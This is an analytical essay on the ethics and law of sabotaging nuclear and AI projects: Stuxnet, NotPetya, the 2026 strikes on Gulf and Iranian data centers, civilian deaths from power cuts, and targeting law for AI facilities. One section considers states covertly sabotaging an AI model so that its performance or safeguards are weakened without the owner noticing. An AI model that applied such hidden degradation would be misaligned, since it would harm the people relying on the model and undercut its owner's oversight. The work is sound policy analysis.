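The disagreement about Stuxnet's effect is partly about what to count. According to the Cato Institute, Iran's stock of low-enriched uranium grew from 839 kilograms in 2008 to 8,271 in 2013. The stock might have grown faster without Stuxnet, so this increase doesn't prove that the sabotage failed. Iran had about 5,000 spare centrifuges in the summer of 2010, so Langner thinks that destroying every running machine at once would have gained no more time.

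An attack that hurts nobody can be proportionate even if it achieves little. But people who praise Stuxnet usually compare it with an air strike, and that comparison is fair only if the worm disrupted the weapons program about as much as a strike would have.

### How far did it spread?

Stuxnet infected roughly 100,000 computers, most of them in Iran. Vićić and colleagues repeat a popular story that it escaped because of a coding error. Langner says this is technically impossible, because the infected controllers at Natanz held only the code that did the damage, not the code that made copies. He thinks contractors who worked at Natanz carried it on their laptops to other clients, whose networks spread it further. The worm also sent its makers information about the computers it infected, so he concludes that they expected and accepted its spread.

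If he is right, the infections were deliberate, because the later version seems to have needed other people's computers to carry it into the plant. Still, the plan did not rely on harming those people. Singer (2015), in *Stuxnet and Its Hidden Lessons on the Ethics of Cyberweapons*, explains that the worm became inert on a machine without the right Siemens software, that each infected computer could pass it to at most three others, and that it would erase itself in 2012. Secretly using a stranger's laptop to carry the worm is wrong in the way trespassing is wrong, but it is much less serious than holding the stranger hostage.

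The Iranian engineers have a stronger complaint, because the plan worked partly by getting people blamed for failures they had not caused. Singer writes that Stuxnet neither hurt nor killed anyone, which is true of physical injuries. But Vićić and colleagues point out that leaders facing such failures may suspect disloyalty as well as incompetence. In Iran, an engineer accused of sabotage could face punishment much worse than dismissal.

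### Was Stuxnet an ethical weapon?

In *Permissible Preventive Cyberwar* (2014), George Lucas, a philosopher who taught at the US Naval Academy, defends preventive cyberattacks restricted to justified military targets. He thought Stuxnet was remarkably discriminating. He wrote that unless you are running exactly 984 centrifuges, "you have nothing to fear from this worm." The number comes from the layout of Natanz, where one controller managed up to six groups of 164 centrifuges (6 × 164 = 984).

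Singer makes a similar case about proportionality by comparing Stuxnet with Israel's 1981 raid on Osirak. In that raid, Israeli aircraft dropped sixteen 2,000-pound bombs and killed eleven people by his count, or four by Ruys's. The Christian Century's *The values and moral quandaries of cyber war*, a review of a later book by Lucas, suggests that Stuxnet could be one of the most ethical weapons yet made.

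Dipert (2010), in *The Ethics of Cyberwarfare*, argued that just-war principles do not straightforwardly apply to cyberwarfare. Cook (2010), in *‘Cyberation’ and Just War Doctrine*, replied that cyberwarfare differs from other warfare more in degree than in kind, and that ordinary war has always had unclear cases too. Cook seems to be right about Stuxnet, since asking who suffers from a broken rotor is no harder when code broke it. Just-war principles help less with an operation that only steals or confuses. Al Lewis, in *Just Short of Cyberwar*, would judge cyberattacks by separate principles for force short of war.

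Lucas and Singer have a good argument that Stuxnet was better than bombing. That doesn't show Stuxnet was justified, because its makers could also have kept negotiating. The worm was a preventive attack on a country that had not yet built the weapon they feared. If bombing Natanz would have been unjust, sabotaging it was probably unjust too, though much less harmful.

The *Tallinn Manual* is a study of how international law applies to cyber warfare. Arms Control Law's *Stuxnet an “Act of Force” Against Iran* (2013) quotes a newspaper report in which Michael Schmitt, who led the experts who wrote the manual, said they agreed unanimously that Stuxnet was an act of force. They disagreed about whether its effects were severe enough to make it an "armed attack." The United Nations Charter bans most uses of force but mentions a right of self-defense only in the case of an armed attack, so Iran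 may have been the victim of an illegal act without having the right to answer with force.

A second objection to Stuxnet is that nobody had to answer for it. After Osirak, Israel told the United Nations why it had attacked, and other governments could examine its reasons and condemn the raid. No government gave such an explanation for Stuxnet. If the attackers had been wrong about Natanz, Iran could not have corrected them, since it did not know that anyone was accusing it. However, one advantage of the secrecy was that Iran's leaders had no attack to avenge while they blamed bad parts for the damage.

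Singer quotes Langner as saying that Stuxnet could be considered "a textbook example" of a just-war approach because it killed nobody, but that in the long run it had "opened Pandora's box." Langner feared that others would copy its methods. Aanonsen, drawing on the political scientist Jon Lindsay, replies that the code was written for Natanz and was of little direct use anywhere else. But governments can still follow Stuxnet's example without reusing its code. In 2012 Iran destroyed data on more than 35,000 computers at the oil company Saudi Aramco, and in 2012 and 2013 it disrupted American banks. Some analysts see the bank attacks as revenge for Stuxnet, others as a response to sanctions. Aanonsen also lists a 2020 Iranian attack on Israeli water systems that created a risk of chlorine poisoning.

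The "cyber Pearl Harbor" that American officials predicted has not happened. But if some of these attacks were retaliation for Stuxnet, then sabotage meant to harm only machines led to careless attacks on companies and the public.

### NotPetya

Stuxnet did little damage outside Natanz, but other malicious code has done far more. On June 27, 2017, attackers hid a destructive program, later named NotPetya, in an update to accounting software that many Ukrainian businesses used to file their taxes. It looked like ransomware, but paying the ransom did not bring the files back. It crippled banks, government offices and hospitals in Ukraine, and within hours it spread through the networks of multinational companies with offices there.

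The Danish shipping company Maersk had to rebuild about 4,000 servers and 45,000 personal computers. The American drugmaker Merck lost so much production that it borrowed doses of a vaccine from a US government stockpile. The White House estimated the worldwide damage at about $10 billion. In February 2018 the American and British governments blamed the Russian military, but Russia denied responsibility.

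Both programs infected computers far from their targets. Stuxnet did almost no damage to those computers because it checked whether it had reached the right kind of plant before it attacked, but NotPetya wrecked whatever it could infect. NotPetya also spread partly by using a tool that the US National Security Agency had developed and failed to keep secret, which supports Langner's worry about weapons that other people can reuse.

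A cyberattack is not inherently harmless. Stuxnet's makers spent years preparing it and, according to Langner, knew the Natanz plant in great detail. Slayton's *What Is the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance?* uses the operation to argue that attackers lose much of their advantage when their target is physical equipment. A government that thinks a rival is months away from superintelligence may not have years to learn how to attack only the right machines.

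### Did sabotage replace violence or postpone it?

Iran's enemies used sabotage and assassination during the same period, although Delaney treats assassination as a step beyond sabotage. In January 2010, while Stuxnet was active, a bomb killed the physicist Masoud Alimohammadi in Tehran. That November, attackers on motorcycles killed the nuclear scientist Majid Shahriari and wounded another, Fereydoon Abbasi. Two more men connected with the program died in similar attacks by January 2012, and in 2020 an ambush killed Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, who had led Iran's military nuclear work. Iran blamed Israel for the killings.

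In July 2020 an explosion and fire destroyed about three-fourths of a new centrifuge assembly plant at Natanz, according to The Intercept (2021), and another blast damaged centrifuges there the following April. News reports described the April attack as aimed at the electricity supply, but Albright believed the centrifuges were the real target, because power is easy to restore.

On June 13, 2025, Israel began bombing Iran. It killed more than a dozen nuclear scientists, including Abbasi, who had survived the attack in 2010. On June 22 the United States bombed Natanz and two other nuclear sites. Stuxnet, which researchers had discovered fifteen years earlier, was designed to sabotage Natanz covertly and was supposed to make bombing it unnecessary. Iranian officials later counted more than 1,000 dead from the twelve-day war, and about 30 people died in Israel.

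One can still reasonably argue that Stuxnet helped keep the peace for a time. Aanonsen skeptically describes the idea that cyberattacks can work as a "pressure-release," letting leaders act without going to war. In 2019, for example, the United States launched a cyberattack on Iranian missile-control systems on the same day that President Trump rejected a conventional strike. Some writers also credit Stuxnet with helping to bring Iran to the negotiations that produced the 2015 nuclear agreement, which the United States left in 2018.

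Nobody knows whether Israel would have bombed Natanz in 2008 without Stuxnet. If it would have, Stuxnet may have helped put off a war for seventeen years. That would be a large benefit even though the war eventually came, because the delay gave people time to live their lives and governments time to find a settlement.

Lindsay argues that cyberattacks are most attractive when deterrence is intact, meaning that both sides already fear an open war. On this view, Israel and the United States used sabotage while the risks of bombing restrained them, and the sabotage itself did not restrain anyone. Later events fit this explanation. Israel bombed Iran in 2025, after it had badly weakened Iran's air defenses and its ally Hezbollah, which made bombing less dangerous for Israel.

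### Can a secret act serve as a public threat?

Hendrycks and colleagues compare the covert sabotage of an AI project to Stuxnet. They consider it an advantage that some of these attacks leave few visible signs and so cause little diplomatic trouble. They also want each side's readiness to sabotage the other to be common knowledge, so that nobody misreads an attack.

The aims of deterring a rival openly and sabotaging it secretly conflict only partly. A government can announce a policy and hide particular operations, much as navies admit to having missile submarines but conceal where they are. But sabotage, unlike a missile strike, can be mistaken for bad luck, and a government that makes this mistake doesn't learn that it has crossed a line. For a long time, Iran replaced its broken centrifuges and carried on.

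Vićić and colleagues use a formal model to show how hidden sabotage could persuade a government to give up a weapons program. As an invented example, suppose a government thinks its design has a 50 percent chance of being sound. It expects a sound design to fail 20 percent of trials and a bad one to fail 80 percent. If sabotage makes one trial fail and the government doesn't know the cause, its estimate that the design is sound falls to 0.10 ÷ (0.10 + 0.40), or 20 percent. If sanctions are also making the project expensive, the government may abandon it.

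Now suppose that the government expects sabotage, and believes that a rival's interference would make even a sound design fail 80 percent of the time. After a failed trial, it still thinks there is a 50 percent chance that the design is sound, so it is more likely to continue. Vićić and colleagues find that in the extreme case the attacker gains nothing from sabotage but has to keep spending resources on it, because stopping would embolden the target further. MAIM is supposed to make every government expect sabotage, which is when hidden sabotage is least persuasive, though it might still damage the project.

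Hendrycks and colleagues note that training runs are hard to predict even without bugs, which makes sabotage easier to hide. For the same reason, a government that expects sabotage could also mistake its own engineers' errors for an attack and retaliate against a rival that had done nothing.

Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, rate the risk of war as high in a world where governments hold back each other's AI projects by threatening sabotage. They think such a world is stable only if governments can see one another's projects and interfere with them. Laboratories would need security good enough to keep out terrorists but poor enough to let in rival governments, and it is hard to imagine anyone deliberately maintaining that balance.

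### Damage that nobody notices

A broken centrifuge stops enriching uranium and usually causes no further harm, but a damaged AI model may keep working. Hendrycks and colleagues describe sabotage that leaves a system with lackluster performance after training. If the owner notices, it can discard or retrain the system, and nobody gets hurt. Otherwise, the owner may sell the system to hospitals and power companies, where its mistakes would harm patients and customers.

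The danger is greater if the saboteur acted because it feared the owner would lose control of the system. Hidden damage might also weaken the safeguards, making that loss of control more likely.

The saboteur would not intend any of this harm, so a defender of the sabotage could appeal to double effect. But on Walzer's stricter version of the doctrine, the saboteur would probably have to give up secrecy to protect civilians. Langner observed that Stuxnet's makers had no technical means of calling it off and could have done so only by phoning Natanz or Tehran. The saboteur of an AI model would have to make a similar call before the owner used the model in a hospital. The call would expose the operation and let the owner repair the model, so the government responsible would be strongly tempted to say nothing.

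## Whom does an attack on a data center or its power supply harm?

Until 2026 nobody had much evidence about what happens to civilians when a drone or missile hits a data center. Some emerged within days of February 28, when the United States and Israel began a war against Iran. The war is poor evidence about whether MAIM would work, because neither side was trying to stop the other from building superintelligence, but it is better evidence about whom such attacks harm.

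### Iran's strikes on Amazon

Before sunrise on March 1, Iranian Shahed drones hit two data centers in the United Arab Emirates (UAE). Both belong to Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents computing and storage to other organizations. *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, published by the British defense institute RUSI, argues that Iran very probably aimed at both, because its drones had been hitting other targets in the Gulf fairly precisely and a data center is hard to miss.

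Iran's target in Bahrain is less clear. According to Chan (2026), in *Iran’s revenge*, Amazon said a drone landed near a third data center there and damaged it. Just Security's legal analysis, *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers*, leaves open whether the drone narrowly missed its target. If Iran was aiming at something else, the damage was collateral in the ordinary sense.

AWS divides each region into at least three "availability zones," groups of data centers far enough apart that one fire or flood should not disable two of them. The March 1 strikes impaired two of the three zones in the UAE and one in Bahrain, so the usual backup arrangements failed. Abuwasel (2026), in *The Legal and Policy Fallout from Data Center Strikes*, lists outages at three large banks (Abu Dhabi Commercial Bank, Emirates NBD and First Abu Dhabi Bank), the payment companies Hubpay and Alaan, the data company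 Snowflake, and Careem, a taxi app widely used in the region. Some affected companies had no business in the Middle East and had not known that their computing ran through the region.

The harm to civilians is easy to overstate. According to The Stack, Abu Dhabi Commercial Bank blamed a regional IT disruption for the failure of its app and did not mention AWS. Chan described the disruption as localized and limited compared with the worldwide outages that software faults at AWS have caused. But Georgia Tech describes widespread disruption to banking in the UAE, and the outage was no less harmful to someone in Abu Dhabi who could not pay a bill because it was confined to the region.

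Iran's Revolutionary Guards said they had attacked the sites for supporting American military and intelligence networks. Iranian state media added that the US military was using AI systems hosted on AWS, including Anthropic's Claude, to analyze intelligence and simulate battles. The Guards also said they intended the strikes to find out what part the data centers played in such work, which suggests they did not know. RUSI's analysts think it highly unlikely that Iran knew whether the American or Israeli military used these particular buildings. *Clouds of war* (2026), from the United Nations' disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, found no public information that could settle the question, and The Intercept (2026) reported that no outsider knew whether the strikes had hindered any army.

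Drone activity disrupted AWS in Bahrain again in late March, and on April 1 an Iranian strike damaged an Amazon site there, according to *Amazon's Bahrain cloud centre hit in Iran strike, reports say* (Pattanaik, 2026). The next day, Iranian state media claimed an attack on an Oracle data center in Dubai, NDTV reported. Iran also claimed to have targeted Microsoft, which denied that anything had hit its facilities.

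In April Iran threatened Stargate UAE, a $30 billion computing complex under construction in Abu Dhabi for OpenAI and its partners. Iran's armed forces released a video with a map that supposedly showed the site. The caption read, "Nothing stays hidden from our sight." The location had not been public, but two people familiar with the project confirmed it to Reuters. It is near an air base that hosts American troops, according to *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (The Straits Times, 2026).

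Fighting resumed in July after a lull. The conflict monitor ACLED recorded strikes on a data center in Askar, Bahrain, on July 18 and 21 and on another in Zallaq on July 24, according to ICT Business. Satellite images support Iran's claim to have damaged both. Iran explained the July 21 attack partly by Amazon's work for American military intelligence, but TechSpot's *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain* (2026) reports that Iran also called it retaliation for an American strike on Darkhovin, an unfinished Iranian nuclear power plant. Destroying servers in Bahrain could conceivably slow American intelligence work, but it could not protect a power plant that the United States had already bombed.

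### Strikes on data centers in Iran

The United States and Israel reportedly bombed data centers too. Lawfare dates the bombing of at least two to March 5. SMEX, a digital rights group based in Beirut, places them in Tehran and says one reportedly had links to the Revolutionary Guards. There is little public information about what else was on the servers.

More is known about Bank Sepah, a state bank that pays the salaries of much of Iran's military. On March 11 a missile destroyed its digital security center in Tehran during the military payroll run, according to Iran International's *Missile hit Sepah Bank digital security center in Tehran* (2026). Online banking stopped at Bank Sepah and Bank Melli, another state bank, but cards still worked. An apparent cyberattack had disrupted both banks the day before, according to The Jerusalem Post, so the missile did not cause all of the disruption.

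Iranian media said strikes on a bank in Tehran that night killed an unspecified number of staff. Iran's foreign minister said the building was a branch of Bank Sepah, the country's oldest bank, and was full of employees. Oman Observer's *Iran signals it will hit US, Israeli economic and tech targets* (2026) reports that Iran's military then threatened American and Israeli banks and told people across the region to stay a kilometer away from them.

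The strike closest to what MAIM proposes hit Sharif University of Technology in Tehran on April 6. The university's data center supported Iran's AI platform and other digital services, according to The New Arab's *Iran top university struck as US-Israeli war cripples healthcare system* (2026). Several countries had sanctioned the university over alleged work for the missile program, and Israel had said it would attack military facilities inside Iranian universities. Sharif University of Technology (2026) said the strike destroyed servers and decades of research data.

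Bernama's *US, Israel Attack Another University in Tehran* (2026) reported no deaths at Sharif. Arab Times' *Airstrike Hits Tehran’s Sharif University, Disrupts Online Systems* (2026) cites an economics professor who told the Associated Press that the students had already left because of the war and that all the university's web services were down. The empty campus probably saved lives, but it also left students dependent on the online classes that the strike interrupted.

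### Deaths, damage and lost services

Among the strikes with a reasonably clear public record, deaths were reported only from the one on the bank in Tehran, and no number was given. Amazon's statements about March 1 describe damaged buildings, lost power, and water damage from firefighting, but no casualties. Bahrain's interior ministry did not say whether the April 1 strike had hurt anyone. Data centers employ few people for their size, and even fewer are there when drones strike before sunrise.

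Nobody seems to have counted the people harmed by the loss of services. SMEX warns that hospitals cut off from patient records could give the wrong drugs or miss operations, but it doesn't report a case of this happening. The lack of a count doesn't mean that nobody was harmed. If a diabetic in Dubai died because a failed payment left her without insulin, her death certificate would mention diabetes rather than the failed payment.

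The damage was worse than it first appeared. In the spring AWS told customers that its UAE region could not reliably support their applications and that repairs would take months. Its Bahrain region went completely offline in April, so the missiles that struck there in July probably interrupted very little. On September 15 Amazon announced that it could not restore any data or resources held only in Bahrain or only in one of the three UAE zones (Markovic, 2026, *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain*). Work on the other two zones continued, and Amazon promised its next report on Bahrain for early 2027.

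Amazon said in the same announcement, also quoted in *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026), that most customers had moved elsewhere by then, using backups or data they could still reach. It did not say how many had not moved, or what they lost. Abuwasel had warned in March about the particular risk to organizations that governments in the region require to keep their data inside the country. Their backups may have been in the same damaged region, so a company could lose its records because it had obeyed the law.

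As far as anyone can tell, people mostly lose money, time and records when a commercial data center is bombed. Those losses are serious for someone whose business depends on the records, but much less serious than being killed. The harm stayed at this level partly because Abu Dhabi still had electricity.

### How a power cut kills

Hendrycks and colleagues' escalation ladder puts disabling a data center's cooling on the same step as disabling a nearby power plant, but the two attacks harm different people. When a data center's cooling fails, the chips shut down and the loss falls on the owner and its customers. A power plant usually supplies the people living nearby as well, so disabling it can also harm them.

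When the power fails, water is often the first problem. Electric pumps lift it to the upper floors of tall buildings and maintain pressure in the mains, and treatment plants need power to make it safe to drink. Sewage pumps also stop, and untreated waste can get into rivers that people drink from. In Bahrain and Kuwait, most drinking water comes from desalination, often at plants that also generate electricity, so one attack could cut off both water and power.

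Hospitals have generators, but these sometimes fail to start, and they run only as long as someone can deliver fuel. People who use oxygen machines at home may have only a few hours of battery. A gas boiler won't heat a house without electricity for its pump and controls, and in cities where a central plant pipes hot water to apartment blocks, the pipes can freeze and burst if the pumps stop in winter. Old and sick people depend on air conditioning to survive a Gulf summer.

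The harm from a power outage depends heavily on how long it lasts, because batteries, fuel tanks and water towers cover the first hours or days and then run out at about the same time.

### New York and Texas

The best measurement of the harm from a short outage comes from New York City. On August 14, 2003, a failure that began in Ohio cut power to about 50 million people in the United States and Canada, and New York was without full power for more than a day. In *Lights Out*, Anderson and Bell (2012) used daily death records from 1987 to 2005 to estimate how many New Yorkers would have died on August 14 and 15 without the blackout, given the season and the weather. They found that deaths from accidents had risen by 122 percent and deaths from disease by 25 percent, about 90 extra deaths in all, compared with the handful that early reports attributed to the blackout.

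The estimated increase in accidental deaths is uncertain because such deaths are few, and the plausible range runs from 28 to 287 percent. The increase in deaths from disease is more certain. Anderson and Bell also found no dip in the death rate after the blackout, so it had not merely killed people who would have died within days anyway.

Texas had a longer outage in worse weather in February 2021, when a winter storm froze gas wells and power plants. More than 4.5 million homes lost electricity, some for several days. The state's health department attributed 246 deaths to the storm, most of them from cold. BuzzFeed News estimated about 700 deaths, with a range of 426 to 978, by comparing deaths that week with a statistical model of how many Texans would normally have died.

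The two Texas numbers differ partly because officials looked for a known cause in each case, while the model counted every death above the expected number. The official count misses people such as a man with heart disease who dies in a freezing apartment, and the model's count includes people whom the cold would have killed even with the heating on. Neither number isolates the effect of losing power, but the New York study suggests that official counts tend to be too low.

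### Ukraine and Iraq

Russia began a deliberate campaign of large-scale attacks on Ukraine's power system on October 10, 2022, and has repeated the attacks every winter since. In September 2024, United Nations human rights monitors reported that the year's attacks had interrupted water, sewage, heating and medical care, and warned that outages could last 4 to 18 hours a day in the coming winter. In January 2026, an attack left about 6,000 apartment buildings in Kyiv, roughly half the city's total, without heat in freezing weather. The mayor urged residents to leave if they had somewhere else to go.

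No accepted figure exists for how many Ukrainians have died because of the outages. Observers can count the people a missile kills at a power station, but deaths from outages are harder to count because millions of Ukrainians have moved, death records from occupied areas are incomplete, and the effects of cold and missed treatment are hard to separate from the war's other effects. The toll would certainly have been higher without imported electricity, donated generators, and repair crews, some of whom died when Russia struck the same site again. A low toll would therefore not show that the attacks posed little danger to civilians.

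Iraq in 1991 is the worst and most disputed case. In six weeks of bombing, the American-led coalition reduced Iraq's electricity generation to a few percent of its prewar level. Water treatment and sewage pumping largely stopped, and cholera and typhoid spread. *Effect of the Gulf War on Infant and Child Mortality in Iraq* (Ascherio et al., 1992) reports a survey from that autumn, in which interviewers visited households in 271 places across the country and asked mothers about the births and deaths of their children. The survey found that the death rate among children under five had roughly tripled since the war began, and the paper estimated more than 46,900 extra deaths between January and August.

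Beth Daponte, a demographer who had worked on Iraq at the US Census Bureau, estimated in 1993 that the Gulf War had directly killed about 3,500 civilians and that about 111,000 more had died in 1991 from its effects on health. If she was even roughly right, the damage to water, power and medical care killed some thirty times as many civilians as the bombs did.

Estimates of the deaths call for caution because Iraq went through sanctions, two failed uprisings and the flight of more than a million people in the same months, and no survey could assign each death to one cause. The government also had a motive to exaggerate. Dyson and Cetorelli (2017), in *Changing Views on Child Mortality and Economic Sanctions in Iraq*, argue that it rigged a famous 1999 survey, and that surveys made after its fall show no huge and lasting rise in child deaths from 1991 on. Deaths could still have spiked briefly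 in 1991, but this finding makes the larger estimates harder to trust.

These cases show that the number of deaths in a blackout depends on the weather, how long the outage lasts, and above all whether clean water keeps flowing. New York got its power back before most of its reserves ran out. Iraq did not, and sanctions made spare parts hard to buy. The cases don't provide a death rate that could be applied to another blackout.

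### Who shares the electricity?

The International Energy Agency's *Energy and AI* (2025) reports that data centers used about 415 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, or 1.5 percent of the world's total, and projects that this amount will more than double by 2030. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimated the share in the United States at 4.4 percent in 2023. The share was about 22 percent in Ireland in 2024 and about a quarter in Virginia in 2023. These figures predate much of the recent building boom, so the shares are probably higher now.

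A single AI site can use as much power as a city. Stargate UAE's first phase is planned at one gigawatt. An average American home uses about 1.2 kilowatts, so the site would use as much electricity as about 830,000 homes. The harm from an attack on its power supply would depend on who else is connected to that supply, not on the site's size.

Suppose a region's power plants can produce 22 gigawatts and its customers need 20, including 1 for an AI data center. A rival disables a one-gigawatt plant beside the data center. The region can still produce 21 gigawatts, and the data center draws on the whole grid rather than just that plant, so the attack cuts off power to neither the data center nor any other customer.

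To cause a shortage, the rival has to disable more than 2 gigawatts. If it disables 5, the region can produce only 17 gigawatts and is 3 short. Even if the grid operator cuts off the data center first, other customers have to give up 2 gigawatts, as much as 1.7 million American homes with about four million residents use. If a day without power killed people at the same rate as in New York in 2003, around 45 of those residents would die. If the government considers the AI project vital, it may keep the data center running and cut off 3 gigawatts of other customers instead.

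Attacking an ordinary power plant on a shared grid is unlikely to stop an AI project unless the attack is large enough to hurt a great many other people. The US Air Force officer Thomas Griffith found something similar in *Strategic Attack of National Electrical Systems* (1994), a study of wars from the Second World War to Iraq. Bombing the grid seldom did much to stop armed forces, because they need only a small part of a country's electricity and have first claim on it.

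A more precise option for the rival is to disable the substation that connects the data center to the grid. Large transformers can take years to replace, and few other customers may depend on that substation. But the data center probably has diesel generators, and the sudden loss of a very large customer can disturb the grid. In July 2024, a power line fault in northern Virginia made about 60 data centers switch to backup supplies at once. Demand fell by about 1,500 megawatts, and grid operators had to intervene to keep the voltage from rising too far. They succeeded, so this danger is probably manageable, though it would grow with the size of the site.

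Developers have been installing gas turbines to power data centers on site, largely because a grid connection can take years to get. If a plant supplies only the data center, destroying it would shut down the chips without cutting off the neighbors' power. The attack would still endanger anyone working at the plant, and cutting the gas pipeline instead might also cut off heating in the towns along it. Many such plants also sell spare power to the grid or serve as a stopgap until the grid connection is ready, so a rival would need recent information about who depends on them.

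An attack on a nuclear plant that powers a data center could cause a meltdown as well as a loss of electricity. Amazon has a data center campus beside the Susquehanna nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, and other technology companies have arranged to buy reactor power. A reactor keeps producing heat after it shuts down, and it needs working pumps to carry that heat away. At Fukushima in 2011, the reactors shut down as designed after the earthquake, but the tsunami knocked out the power for their cooling systems, and three of them melted down. About 150,000 people left their homes. Japanese officials have attributed more than 2,000 deaths in the prefecture, mostly among the elderly, to the disruption and stress of the disaster. A United Nations scientific committee has found no health effects among residents that it could trace directly to radiation.

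A cyberattack that only disconnected such a plant from the grid would probably cause an ordinary shutdown, with diesel generators running the pumps. A missile that missed the data center and hit those generators could do much more harm. As far as the public record shows, the American strike on Darkhovin carried no such risk because the plant was still under construction.

### How does this compare with bombing a city?

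The city of Hiroshima estimates that the atomic bomb had killed about 140,000 people there by the end of 1945, and McNamara's missiles carried warheads many times more powerful. By Anderson and Bell's figure, it would take more than 1,500 blackouts like New York's to kill as many people as the Hiroshima bomb. The known death toll from the 2026 strikes on data centers is too low for a comparison to be of much use. A government that threatened only data centers would threaten civilians with far less harm than its predecessors did.

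A long national power failure may kill people on a scale comparable to a nuclear attack. Ascherio's estimate for Iraqi children is about a third of the toll at Hiroshima, and Daponte's estimate for all civilians is close to the full toll. Even if the true numbers were half as large, the comparison would be warranted. One important difference is that people dying from a lack of clean water can still be saved if somebody repairs the pumps, so an attacker who stops, or lets in spare parts, can prevent most of the deaths. An attacker who refuses is responsible for that refusal as well as for the original strike.

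Dworkin's question, what the attacker would do if the civilians were out of danger, is a better test of whether such deaths are side effects than their number alone. Suppose every home and hospital near an AI project had its own reliable power supply. A rival that wanted only to stop the chips would welcome this, since it could cut the project's power without hurting anyone. For such a rival, the civilian blackout is a side effect, although it could still be far out of proportion to the gain.

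A rival that hoped to make the public cold and angry enough to force its government to give up the project would have to find another way to hurt people. This motive has a precedent. After the 1991 war, Colonel John Warden, one of the main planners of the air campaign, told The Washington Post that Saddam Hussein could not restore Iraq's electricity without foreign help, which the coalition could offer in return for concessions. "It gives us long-term leverage," he said. The coalition had this leverage because Iraqis needed the electricity.

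Iran's strikes on Amazon's data centers probably had mixed motives. RUSI's analysts suggest three: to frighten investors away from the Gulf and so impose costs on America's allies, to hamper or learn about military computing, and to bring the war home to ordinary people by disrupting their lives. The failed banking apps were a side effect only under the military motive, and Iran seems to have known too little about the servers to expect much military benefit. Bringing the war home depended on civilians noticing the disruption. Frightening investors away required them to lose money and confidence, though it did not require people in Abu Dhabi to lose taxi service.

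Hendrycks and colleagues want only to stop dangerous projects, and their reasoning does not require anyone to go without heat. But a government that reads "a nearby power plant" on a rival's list of targets cannot see the rival's motives, and will reasonably prepare for a blackout. If the chips are the real target, naming the cooling system or the data center's own substation instead of the power plant would make the list clearer and the attack more likely to succeed.

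## When is it lawful to attack a data center, or to threaten to?

Two bodies of international law apply to an attack on a data center. The United Nations Charter governs whether a country may use force. The law of armed conflict, also called international humanitarian law, governs what it may hit once fighting starts, and it binds aggressor and victim equally. Even if Iran had no right to attack the Emirates, some of the targets it hit there may have been lawful.

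Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, is the main treaty on targeting. China has joined it, but Iran, Israel and the United States have not. Governments generally accept its central rules as customary law, which also binds countries that have not joined the treaty.

### What an attacker has to establish

An army may attack an object only if it is a military objective. To qualify, the object must make an effective contribution to the enemy's military action through its nature, location, use or purpose (meaning its intended future use). Destroying, capturing or disabling it must also offer a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. An object that fails either condition is a civilian object.

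The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes and interprets these rules, reads the test strictly. Its *International Humanitarian Law and the Challenges of Contemporary Armed Conflicts* (2024) requires a close connection between the object and the fighting. A power station that supplies a military headquarters can qualify, but an attacker may not classify a whole national grid as a target. It also may not attack a civilian object to weaken the enemy's economy, frighten the enemy's leaders or force the enemy to negotiate. By this standard, the "long-term leverage" that Colonel Warden saw in Iraq's ruined power plants did not justify bombing them, though the coalition could say that some of the plants also served Iraq's army. The looser American military manual does not require the contribution to be "direct" or "proximate."

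An attacker in doubt about whether an object is civilian must presume that it is. The American manual contains the same presumption. Just Security adds that doubt is a matter of degree, and that how much an attacker may tolerate depends partly on the value of the target and the harm a mistake would do. The attacker must also do everything feasible to check beforehand. Iran said it struck Amazon's data centers to find out what they were used for, which this rule forbids.

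An attack on a military objective must also be proportionate, which means that the expected harm to civilians must not be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage, the only gain that counts. The rule of precautions requires the attacker to choose weapons and timing that reduce the harm, to warn civilians when circumstances allow, and to call off the attack if the harm begins to look excessive. If two targets offer a similar military advantage, the attacker must choose the one that endangers civilians less.

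### Three kinds of AI facility

A commercial cloud site like the ones Iran hit in the Emirates is a lawful target only if that particular building is serving an army or is about to. Amazon's contracts with the Pentagon aren't enough. Just Security found no public evidence that the buildings were being used this way or were about to be. American rules generally require contractors to keep Defense Department data in the United States or on the department's own premises. An army would be more likely to use a Gulf site to run AI close to the fighting, since distance slows the responses. If no army was using the buildings and none was almost certain to use them later, the strikes were unlawful.

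*AWS in the Cross-Hairs* (Moffet and Travers 2026) calls the Iranian strikes likely war crimes. The public evidence can't support that claim, because individual guilt depends on what Iranian commanders knew. But even an honest commander would have had trouble finding out what a building was being used for. *Bombing Clouds* (Buzatu 2026) explains that cloud providers move work between buildings according to demand, and that outsiders can't see which building is doing what. An attacker with accurate information one day could therefore bomb the wrong site the next. Buzatu also rejects treating every cloud site as military once an army uses any part of the cloud.

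A site that runs military AI is an easier case. The Intercept reports that Microsoft reserves two cloud regions for the Pentagon, served by data centers in Iowa and Virginia. Ioannis Kalpouzos, a legal scholar it interviewed, thinks a data center used solely or mainly by the military is a lawful target in a war.

A data center where a company trained a model is harder to classify. American forces reportedly used Anthropic's Claude to speed up their air strikes on Iran, and Anthropic built Claude partly in an $11 billion Amazon data center in Indiana. Kalpouzos thinks that past training doesn't make the building a target, but that it could become one if engineers there were currently improving the model's military uses, such as its ability to classify objects. If the site were instead training the next general version of Claude, for an army and many millions of ordinary customers, it would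 probably be protected under the ICRC's reading but might not be under the American one. The American reading could therefore work against the United States, which has, by Moffet and Travers' figure, 45 percent of the world's data centers.

The engineers are civilians even if the building is a target. They lose their protection only while they take a direct part in hostilities. *In the Line of Fire* (Hickey, Glick and colleagues, 2026) gives the ICRC's three conditions for this: the act must be likely to cause military harm or to hurt protected people or property, it must cause that harm directly, and it must be designed to help one side against the other. An enemy might argue that someone refining a targeting model during a war meets these conditions. An engineer training a general model almost certainly doesn't, and her death would count as civilian harm in the proportionality test.

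The third case is a laboratory training a frontier model in peacetime, which is the case MAIM is mainly about. The law of targeting applies only in an armed conflict, but a missile strike by one country on another would start one, so the law would cover the first missile. The laboratory would probably not qualify as a military objective, because there is no military action yet for it to contribute to. The attacker could appeal only to the laboratory's purpose, and Just Security would require military use to be planned or almost certain. The attacker would have a real argument if a government had ordered the model to run its missile defenses, but not if a company's model might someday help to design weapons.

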